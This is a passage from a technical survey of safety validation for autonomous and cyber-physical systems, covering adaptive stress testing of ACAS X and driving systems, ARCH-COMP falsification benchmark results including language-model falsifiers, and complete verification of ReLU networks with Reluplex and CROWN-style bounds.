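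The best run often comes from a rollout, and most of a rollout's steps are never added to the tree. The algorithm therefore stores the seeds of the best run so far and returns them at the end, so engineers can replay the failure.

Continuous disturbances cause a difficulty, because two random draws are practically never the same. If the search drew a new disturbance at every visit, it would never try one twice, and the tree would never grow beyond its first level. *Progressive widening* limits the number of options. The search draws a new disturbance at a node only while the number already tried there is below

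k N(s)^α.

With progressive widening, the search can try a new disturbance at a state only if it has tried fewer than kN^α there, where N is the number of visits to that state. Otherwise it has to choose among those it has already tried. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 25 different disturbances after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. At 2,000 visits, the search has tried each one about six times on average. The search converges on the best sequence as the number of iterations goes to infinity, but this gives no guarantee after 2,000 iterations.

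### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues belonged to the team that validated ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version that replaces the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, whereas the ACAS Xu networks advise turns.

Each two-aircraft encounter started from a realistic but dangerous position drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. The search controlled the pilots' turns and speed throughout, and everything about how they flew when they had no advisory. The pilots obeyed every advisory exactly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones. The sensors had no noise. For each of 100 two-aircraft starting positions, the search simulated 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds.

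The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. The results for the other 82 are inconclusive, because the search may have missed a collision or there may have been none to find. The 18% is not a collision rate, because the starting positions were dangerous and the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres. In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and headed for its centre, with random speeds, altitudes and vertical rates. With 1,000 runs per position, the search found collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions.

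The two-aircraft collisions were of several kinds, and most had more than one cause:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, as in the encounter at the start of this section.
- One aircraft turned unusually fast, which left less time before the closest approach.
- A pilot manoeuvred hard against the advisory during the delay and only then obeyed it.
- An aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass.

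Lee and colleagues considered most of these very unlikely in practice. The encounters with three aircraft produced a more useful finding. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some runs, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, got the same advisory and followed the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

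Lee and colleagues compared AST with a baseline of random simulation, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. AST found more collisions the longer it ran, and random simulation found none. Random simulation can find collisions with enough runs. In other studies, researchers used nearly 6 million encounters to estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ for a later prototype. The comparison therefore shows that AST is faster than unguided simulation. Lee and colleagues did not try a search guided by a robustness score, so the comparison does not show whether AST is faster than that.

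They also used a variant called *differential* AST to find collisions that happen with one system but not with another. It feeds the same seeds to two simulators, one with each system, and rewards a failure in the first and a wide miss in the second. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, or 27,000 in total. With ACAS X as the system under test, 28 runs ended in a collision that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, 39 did. Runs from the same starting position may be nearly identical, so the number of starting positions that led to such collisions is a better measure. There were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which is a wider gap. The runs also showed that ACAS X warns pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time if the aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

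### Faults in a flight-management system

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared AST with more baselines. They tested a program from a commercial flight-management system that was still in development. The program predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints and the winds. They counted a turn as a failure if its reported length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

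The predictor needs the complete flight plan before it can run, so it can't be run one step at a time. Moss and colleagues instead treated each of 12 waypoints as a step in the tree search. The search chose the waypoints and winds one after another, and the predictor ran only at the end of each rollout. The disturbance model used a normal distribution for the direction and distance to the next waypoint and for the wind.

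There were three baselines. The first took routes from a database of real airways, as the developers did in their own tests. The second was direct Monte Carlo simulation, which draws waypoints at random from the disturbance model. The third was the *cross-entropy method*, which draws a batch of samples, fits a new distribution to the best of them, and repeats the process with samples from the new distribution. Each method ran the predictor 5,000 times on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

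| Method | Runs that failed | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Database of real routes | 0 | none |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| AST | 4,394 | 61 |

AST made the predictor fail in 88% of runs, but these runs did not each expose a different fault. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly. The search settings probably encouraged this repetition. Moss and colleagues multiplied the reward of a failing run by 100, so a severe failure could score tens of thousands of points. With c = 10, the exploration bonus for a disturbance already tried was never above 30, which did little to steer the search elsewhere once it had found a severe failure. The search also reused its best choice halfway through every rollout.

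Still, AST found some failures that the other methods missed. In one, two waypoints lay about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. Moss and colleagues say it would take simulations of the full flight-management system to determine whether such a fault would endanger a flight.

Their claim that AST also found *more likely* failures is weaker. They report a relative likelihood of 13.1 compared with direct Monte Carlo, but this is a ratio of log-likelihoods, so it does not mean the failures were 13.1 times as likely. If both log-likelihoods are negative, a ratio above 1 means the failures AST found were less likely. The reward also combined likelihood with severity, so the run with the highest reward was not necessarily the most likely failure.

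### Neural networks and human judgement

Tree search becomes difficult when each step involves many disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. At every step, the search chose two accelerations and four sensor errors for each pedestrian. With two pedestrians and 100 steps, it had to choose 1,200 values.

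They trained a neural network to control the environment. The network takes in the state of the simulation and outputs the centre of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbances. After each batch of runs, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) adjusts the network to earn more reward, while limiting the size of each change. The network found more likely collisions than tree search did and needed fewer simulation steps. Much of the difference came from small random sensor errors. Tree search draws every disturbance at random, which added some unnecessary noise at every step and made the whole run less likely. The comparison was also uneven, because the network had access to the simulator's state and tree search did not.

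Later versions need less information. Recurrent networks have their own memory, so they can work from only the starting position and the previous disturbance. Corso and colleagues add in their survey that one such network can cover many starting positions, whereas tree search starts over for each. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) removes the need for a miss distance. Its algorithm first explores with a tree search, then trains a network on what the search found.

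AST also needs a likelihood for every disturbance, which is sometimes unavailable. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a neural network that drives on a simulated highway. The search controlled the eight nearest cars, each of which could change lanes left or right, speed up, brake or carry on. Because drivers react to each other, a realistic probability for each of the 5⁸ (about 390,000) combinations of actions would be very hard to obtain.

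Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the likelihood with human judgement. People labelled moments from simulated drives as dangerous or safe, and a second neural network learned to predict the labels. The search received a reward for reaching moments that this network predicted to be dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the gap to the car ahead.

The evaluation used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that define safe distances and proper reactions. In one of two set-ups, the car behaved unsafely for a median of 32% of the time in the failures found, compared with 21% for a search that used only the gap. But without a disturbance model, the search can no longer distinguish likely failures from unlikely ones.

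### How far to trust the likelihoods

Lee and colleagues point out that their disturbance model overestimated the likelihood of collisions in which pilots suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. Real systems warn pilots about nearby traffic well before the first advisory, which makes such blunders rarer, but the simulator left these warnings out. In the crosswalk study's model, pedestrians on average kept a steady course whatever the car did, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues left a more realistic model for future work.

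A simplified reward can also change the ranking. Two of the crosswalk studies replaced the log-likelihood with a formula based on the Mahalanobis distance M, which for a single disturbance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues subtracted log(1 + M) at each step. In the pedestrian example, the lunge would lose log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the drift 3 × log 2.5 ≈ 2.75, so the lunge would score higher even though the drift is three times as likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) subtracted M itself, which gives the same wrong order, with penalties of 3 for the lunge and 4.5 for the drift. The log-likelihood of a normal disturbance falls with the square of M, so subtracting M²/2 would rank the two correctly.

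Runs of different lengths are even harder to compare. For continuous disturbances, p is a density rather than a probability, so its value depends on the units. Suppose there is one disturbance per step and an engineer switches to a unit half as large. The density at each step halves, which divides the density of a 50-step run by 2⁵⁰ but that of a 36-step run by only 2³⁶. The shorter run's density therefore rises by a factor of about 16,000 relative to the longer run's, even though the disturbances are the same.

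Even with a perfect model, the search may stop before it finds the most likely failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer write that the most likely failure gives an upper bound, since no other failure can be more likely. They also acknowledge that AST can get stuck on a local optimum, in which case the failure it finds does not give that bound. A finished search shows only that the most likely failure is at least as likely as the one it found.

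### Many failures instead of one

Corso, Du and colleagues criticised AST for repeatedly returning the same kind of failure and for returning failures the system could not have avoided. In their simulations, the car often stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked into the car.

They changed the reward in two ways. The first counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run. They trained a network with each version of the reward and sampled 1,000 runs from each network. The car was not at fault in most collisions found with the original reward, but it had behaved improperly in all of those found with the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all when a pedestrian stepped in front of it.

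The second change rewards variety by giving each failing run a bonus equal to its average distance from the best failures so far, multiplied by a constant. To measure the distance between two runs, the program divides both paths into the same number of segments and compares the segments' centres. With this bonus, the search found a wider range of failures. But the distance depends only on where things moved, so two collisions with the same cause can count as different if they happen in different places. A large bonus can also draw the search towards unusual failures at the expense of likely ones.

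Another approach gives up the search for a single best run and samples from the *failure distribution*, which contains only failing runs, each in proportion to its likelihood. A kind of failure that makes up 60% of all failures then makes up about 60% of the sample, even if the single most likely run is of another kind. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) estimates this distribution from V(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in a failure. If V is known, a simulator can produce the failure distribution exactly by choosing each disturbance with probability

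p(x | s) · V(s′) / V(s),

where s′ is the state that x leads to. For example, suppose the probability of failure is now 1%, and a swerve that drivers make 5% of the time would raise it to 10%. The simulator then chooses the swerve with probability 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.01 = 50%. Over a whole run the V terms cancel, except for the one at the start, which is the same for every run.

V is hard to compute because a realistic simulation has far too many states to list. Corso (2021) notes in his thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, that the size of the state space limits this kind of sampling. He makes the problem smaller by solving it separately for each other road user and combining the results.

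Other methods do not use V. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats the task as Bayesian inference, with the disturbance model as the prior and the failure as the observation. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce sequences of disturbances for a given robustness score. Given low scores, the trained model generates many different failures.

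When each test takes a lot of resources, a stand-in that takes fewer can help select which scenarios to test. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a stand-in's results, corrected by a few tests of the real target, to select realistic scenarios that differ from earlier ones. On driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

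## How often falsification tools find known failures

ARCH-COMP, the competition behind the automatic-transmission example, has compared falsification tools every year since 2017. Khandait and colleagues report that the 2026 competition covered eight tools, twelve models and 30 requirements. Besides the car, the F-16 and the levitating magnet, the models include a fuel controller, a pacemaker, five cars following each other in a line, and a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The other five are neural networks that a program generated as test problems.

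Each team runs its tool on its own computers. Most tools make random choices, so each one gets ten trials per requirement, and a trial ends with a counterexample or after 1,500 simulations. The organisers publish the number of successful trials and the mean number of simulations those trials took. They report separate results for signal formats that the teams choose and for a fixed format, such as steps at least 5 seconds apart for the car. The figures below are for the fixed format unless stated otherwise.

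### Random testing as the baseline

The tables also include uniform random testing, which draws every input value from its allowed range with equal probability and ignores the scores. On ten requirements it found a counterexample in all ten trials, after fewer than 100 simulations on average, so success on those requirements is little evidence that a tool is effective.

Seven requirements separate the tools better:

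- AT1: the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds.
- AT54: the car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it.
- AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8.
- CC2: the gap between the last two of the five cars reaches 15 at least once in any 30 seconds.
- CC4: in any 30 seconds, a 5-second stretch begins in which that gap stays at 8 or more.
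- CC5: a rule that links the gap at the front of the line to the gap at the back.
- PM: the pacemaker paces the heart 8 to 15 times in 10 seconds.

Each cell shows the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means the team has no result.

| | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,131.7) |
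| AT54 | 10 (47.9) | 10 (119.0) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161) | 10 (37.4) |
| AT6b | 10 (472.2) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |
| CC2 | 10 (12.4) | 10 (83.5) | 10 (4.2) | 0 | 10 (1.1) | 10 (14.8) |
| CC4 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (43.6) | 8 (522.8) | – | 1 (1,387.3) |
| CC5 | 10 (37.4) | 10 (91.9) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) | 10 (32.2) |
| PM | 6 (575.8) | 10 (129.7) | – | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (201.0) |

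The means for ConBO-LS appear to count each unsuccessful trial as 1,500 simulations. If so, its one success on CC4 took about 373 simulations rather than the mean of 1,387.

Random testing found no violations of AT1 in 15,000 simulations. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows that even with the throttle fully open and the brake off throughout, the car reaches 120.2 after 20 seconds, only 0.2 over the limit. In the fixed format, four throttle values and four brake values determine those 20 seconds. If each had to lie in the most extreme tenth of its range, a random input would meet that condition once in 100 million tries.

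Guiding a search toward inputs likely to cause a failure does not always help it find one. ATheNA's handwritten score for AT1 rewards high throttle and low braking, but its simulated annealing never found a violation.

Guided search can also do worse than random testing. ForeSee falsified CC4 in eight trials but never falsified CC2, which random testing falsifies in about 12 simulations. ARIsTEO, which is not in the table, falsified AT6b in only four trials, while random testing did so in all ten. In *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge*, Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025) cite experiments in which guidance helped most when failures were hard to find. The results for ATheNA, which two of them entered in the competition, fit that pattern on the pacemaker but not on AT1.

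### CRLFal: rewards within a run

CRLFal, introduced in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to choose the input one step at a time, observing the system's response before choosing the next. Adaptive stress testing also works this way, but CRLFal looks for any violation and needs no disturbance model. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same loop, in which the learning agent receives the system's new output and a reward after each input.

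CRLFal changes the reward. The robustness score of AT1 depends only on the car's top speed, so it gives the agent no information about whether a choice made after that peak was good. CRLFal uses a method called causation monitoring, which computes a separate value after each step to measure how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

Two neural networks learn from these rewards. The *actor* takes in the system's current outputs and produces the next input. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from that input, and training adjusts the actor to produce inputs with higher estimated reward.

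CRLFal has results for the 16 requirements on the automatic transmission and the line of cars. It succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of them and in eight of ten on CC4, and it averaged no more than 54 simulations on any requirement. Its developers limited each trial to 100 simulations, so the two failed trials on CC4 might have succeeded with the full 1,500.

These are the most consistent results in the 2026 tables, but they do not show how much the causal reward contributed, because no team entered the same networks with an ordinary robustness reward. The actor may account for some of the success on AT1, which fails at the ends of the allowed range, where networks of this kind often settle. CRLFal also has no results for the magnet or the steam condenser, the two models with neural controllers.

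### GLLMPro: a language model that proposes inputs

GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 at low reasoning effort to suggest inputs, falsified AT1 with its first simulation in all ten trials. The prompt keeps the benchmark's own signal names, which identify one input as a throttle and one output as a speed. Each suggestion includes a short reason and the earlier test it builds on. Discarded suggestions do not count towards the 1,500 simulations.

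Finding a failure on the first simulation does not demonstrate search, because the tool has no scores to learn from yet and the result depends entirely on where it starts. This is also true of conventional tools such as ForeSee, which violated AFC33, a requirement on the fuel controller, with its first simulation in all ten trials. GPT-5's starting point could come from general knowledge about cars or from having seen this benchmark in training. The car model has been public since about 2015, and the competition's reports include ATheNA's guidance to keep the throttle high and the brake low.

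Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and varied the information given to the language model. They used the format where teams choose the signals, with seven throttle values and three brake values. Given only numbered inputs and past scores, a small model, GPT-5-nano, falsified AT1 in nine of ten trials, after 25.2 simulations on average. With the signal names and the requirement added, it succeeded in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote in its reasoning before its first attempt: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

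General knowledge is enough to explain the result on AT1, but memory may also have contributed, because the names and the formula that make the physics clear also identify the benchmark. Part of the success can be explained without either. In this format, four throttle values and two brake values determine what happens in the first 20 seconds, so a search that set each value at random to its minimum or maximum would falsify AT1 about once in 64 runs. Uniform random testing does badly on AT1 because it almost never tries extreme values together.

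Language models that had memorised the known counterexamples should have done better on the harder requirements. GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average for AT54, over three times as many as random testing, and it failed three trials on CC5, where random testing never failed. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier with three language models, ten trials each and a limit of 100 simulations. It never falsified AT51 (the first-gear rule) and falsified AT54 in only one of the 30 trials, although other tools had falsified both in the 2025 competition. The models could still have picked up general hints about the benchmark. Only a test on an unpublished system would settle the matter, and neither team reports one.

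GLLMPro has a large advantage when the names suggest what to try. It needed an average of 4.8 simulations on the pacemaker, whose input is the lowest heart rate it should allow. It also falsified a version of the magnet requirement with a wider tolerance in all ten trials, after about 170 simulations, while ConBO-LS never falsified that version.

### Counterexamples that the validator rejected

Since 2021, the competition has validated the counterexamples that teams report. Teams submit their inputs, and a separate program checks that each input is in the allowed range and violates the requirement, and that the reported score is correct. The first round of checks found configuration errors, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*.

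In the round with free signal formats, FalCAuN reported violations of CC4 in all ten trials, but the validator did not confirm them. FalCAuN learns a finite-state model of the system from its runs and then model-checks it. This requires discrete time, and FalCAuN uses 5-second steps for the line of cars. Consider a requirement that the speed eventually exceed 100. If a car's speed is 94 at one step and 97 at the next but reaches 101 in between, the requirement holds, yet the values at the two steps suggest a violation. FalCAuN can account for the highest and lowest values between steps, but this is not enough when temporal operators are nested, and CC4 nests three.

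Rounding caused another rejection. One fuel-controller requirement, AFC27, allows throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found counterexamples with angles just under that limit, but the submission file format rounded the angles to exactly 61.2, which is not allowed. Khandait and colleagues concluded that both the ARIsTEO team and the validator were right.

The validator can also be wrong. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes inputs for the magnet that the validator rejected but manual inspection found to be correct. The validator's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to find the fault.

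### Why there is no winner

The organisers decline to name a winner. Many table cells are empty because a tool could not handle a requirement or its team did not take the time to run it. CRLFal and FlexiFal support only the fixed format, so the organisers copied their results into the other table. ConBO-LS is at a disadvantage on the car's ten requirements because its budget is shared.

Preparation does not count towards the limit either. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered each model to write their scores. FlexiFal's developers used trial and error to make its initial data set as small as they could while the tool still succeeded, and the table leaves out the simulations this took. Formica and colleagues defend the use of engineers' knowledge because a company testing its own product has that knowledge and should use it. That is reasonable, but it means ATheNA's results depend on its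 developers' knowledge of each model as well as on the tool.

The organisers do not compare running times, because the teams use different computers and different versions of the simulation software. A count of simulations leaves out the time a tool spends choosing inputs. LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per step on the car with its strongest model, which is worthwhile only if simulations are slow.

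Ten trials are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. ForeSee falsified AT1 in five of ten trials in 2025 and eight of ten in 2026, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Random testing had no successes on AFC27, a requirement that limits the error in the air-fuel ratio after a large jump in the throttle. This may reflect a mistake in the set-up, because nearly half of all random inputs in the fixed format contain such a jump, and ForeSee needed only 2.5 simulations on average to falsify the requirement. The same doubt doesn't apply to AT1 and CC4, where random testing failed in both formats and several guided tools also did poorly.

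### The steam condenser

The steam condenser (SC) must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The search controls one input, which can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. No tool falsified SC in 2026, though ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS attempted it in both formats and FalCAuN attempted it in the free one. LLM-Falsifier also failed to falsify it.

In 2025 FReaK, the tool with the linear surrogate, falsified SC in all ten trials, using signals in its own format and 45.1 simulations on average. No tool, including FReaK, has falsified SC with the fixed format of 20 equal steps. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so that year's table contains only failed searches on SC, even though a violation is known to exist.

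Whether a tool finds a known failure depends heavily on how it searches and which signals it may use. If these are poorly matched to the failure, running more simulations or adding a second tool does not reliably compensate. A tool's success on one requirement is also a weak predictor of its success on another, as ForeSee's results on CC2 and CC4 show.

These figures are a much weaker guide to how well the tools find failures that nobody has found yet. A success rate is meaningful only for a requirement with a known counterexample, and developers have had years to adapt their tools to most of these models. A tool that finds 90% of the failures here may find far fewer in a new system. In both years, every tool that tried SB2, one of the artificial models, failed to find a counterexample. Falsifiers cannot prove that no counterexample exists, so the zero in the tables could mean either that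 SB2 has none or that the tools missed it.

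## Complete verification of a neural network

Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether a network can violate a property, even when a search has found no violation. This is possible for ReLU networks because they consist of a finite number of linear pieces.

A tiny network is enough to show the method. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

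Write a for x₁ + x₂ and b for x₁ − x₂. The specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

### A finite number of linear pieces

A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive, and then it passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. Once it is known which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. In the example, the two diagonals of the input square (a = 0 and b = 0) cut it into four triangles:

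| Triangle | ReLU(a) | ReLU(b) | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| top | active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| bottom | inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| left | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so we only need to check the corners. The true maximum is 2, so the specification holds. This check also finds any narrow spike that a million tests would miss, because the ReLUs that form the spike add their own pieces to the list.

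In a larger network, each combination of active and inactive ReLUs gives a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming finds the largest output that satisfies them. But there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network.

### Why the worst case is hard

No method is likely to avoid this growth on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, by turning any 3-SAT problem into a network. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether the clauses in a list, each like "p or q or not r", can all be true at once. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

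Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or q or not r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)),

which is 0 if p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, and 1 for the other seven choices. The network adds up the outputs for all m clauses. Its sum reaches m exactly when every clause is true, so a counterexample to "the sum stays below m" is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

Network inputs can also be fractions, though, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. The proof in the Reluplex paper is meant to rule this out by requiring ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this doesn't exclude fractions, because every p from 0 to 1 meets the requirement. The theorem still holds, because the proof can be fixed by instead requiring p − ReLU(2p − 1) to be zero, which happens only at 0 and 1.

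NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 networks for catching bugs in verifiers. The networks encode random 3-SAT problems with known answers, and four tools solved all of them.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, the 2017 program that first handled the ACAS Xu networks, delays deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint. It then repairs one violated constraint at a time, like the simplex method it extends.

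Suppose the limit in the example were 1.9 instead of 2.5. Reluplex could look for an input with y of at least 1.95, roughly as follows:

1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too low, raise it to 1.95 by raising the output of ReLU(a) to 1.95.
2. The input a is still 0, which does not match that output. Raise a to 1.95 by raising x₁ to 1.95.
3. Now x₁ is above its limit of 1. Lower it to 1 and raise x₂ to 0.95, which keeps a at 1.95.
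4. This makes b = 0.05, but the output of ReLU(b) is still 0. Raise it to 0.05, which brings y to 2.

Every constraint now holds, so (1, 0.95) is a counterexample, and Reluplex found it without solving the active and inactive cases separately. With the original limit of 2.5, no values satisfy all the constraints, and repairs alone might go on forever. Reluplex therefore splits on a ReLU after repairing it five times, solving the problem once with the ReLU active and once with it inactive.

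Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which can fix more ReLUs as active or inactive. Guy Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it undoes the last three at once.

Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three of them in about a second each but reached the four-hour limit whenever it had to split a query into cases. None of the four general-purpose constraint solvers tested solved more than two.

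The main test was ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some of which apply to many networks and some to just one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for settled networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 unknown | 110 hours |
| 2 | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | all hold | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | all hold | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
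| 7 | 1 | unknown | – |
| 8 | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | 1 | holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | 1 | holds | 5.5 hours |

Verifying property 4 took about five minutes per network, and verifying property 6 took more than two days. Some local robustness checks on the same networks took only seconds.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. The researchers later decided that the 35 violations were acceptable. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they could rank "clear of conflict" last even for a distant intruder.

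In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the competition's version of this test, within a limit of 116 seconds each. They split problems that were chosen far less carefully into far more cases per second than Reluplex could, and rely on bounds to close most of those cases early.

### Bounds without splitting

Interval bounds are the fastest to compute. In the example, a and b each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is above 2.5, so the result is "unknown". The bound is loose because it adds two maxima that never occur together. ReLU(a) reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and ReLU(b) only at (1, −1).

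A *linear relaxation* keeps track of how the ReLUs depend on the inputs. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

These three lines enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than 4 but still does not prove the specification. All of the error comes from *unstable* ReLUs, whose inputs can be positive or negative. A ReLU that is always active or always inactive is *stable*, and a single line describes it exactly.

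For deeper networks, a method called CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, substitutes the formulas of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs are left. This requires lower and upper bounds, l and u, for every hidden neuron, which CROWN computes first in the same way.

The lower lines are adjustable, since any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU. The choice of α affects the lower bound on y. Setting α = 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ −2, α = 0.5 gives y ≥ −1, and α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. Upper bounds also use these lower lines whenever a later layer subtracts a ReLU's output. In a large network the best α differs from neuron to neuron, so α-CROWN improves all of them together using the gradient of the bound. The optimization can stop at any point, since every allowed α gives a valid bound.

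### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part. Splitting the example on the sign of a gives:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| a ≥ 0 | 3 | split on b |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 2 | proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 2. The proof needs one case fewer than the full list of triangles because the bound for a ≤ 0 is good enough without splitting on the sign of b. In a large network, one good bound can replace separate checks of an enormous number of sign combinations.

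If the limit is lowered to 1.9 again, the specification no longer holds, and the relaxation leads to a counterexample before any split. Its bound, x₁ + 2, is largest at x₁ = 1, and running the network at (1, 0) gives y = 2. A gradient search would also succeed from most starting points. But in the left triangle, which is a quarter of the square, the output is zero everywhere, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there gets stuck. This is one reason verifiers restart such searches many times.

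Random testing does worse because the counterexamples form a thin strip along the right edge, with an area of 0.1025, or about 2.56% of the square. The chance that 100 uniform samples all miss it is 0.9744¹⁰⁰, about 7.5%. With a limit of 1.99, the strip shrinks to 0.25% of the square and the chance of missing it rises to 78%, but the relaxation still finds the same counterexample with the same calculation.

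### Using the conditions of a split

Each split adds a condition, such as b ≤ 0, that can tighten later bounds. CROWN is fast but ignores these conditions, and linear programming, which uses them, is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the conditions in CROWN's bounds while keeping the method fast.

Suppose a larger network needs an upper bound on 2x₁ − x₂ in the case b ≤ 0. Over the whole square the bound is 3. But b is never positive in this case, so subtracting βb for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the value:

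2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ − β(x₁ − x₂) = (2 − β)x₁ + (β − 1)x₂.

The largest value of the right-hand side over the square is 3 for β = 0, 2 for β = 0.5 and 1 for β = 1. The true maximum in this case is 1. As with α, every allowed β gives a valid bound, and gradient steps on β tighten the bound.

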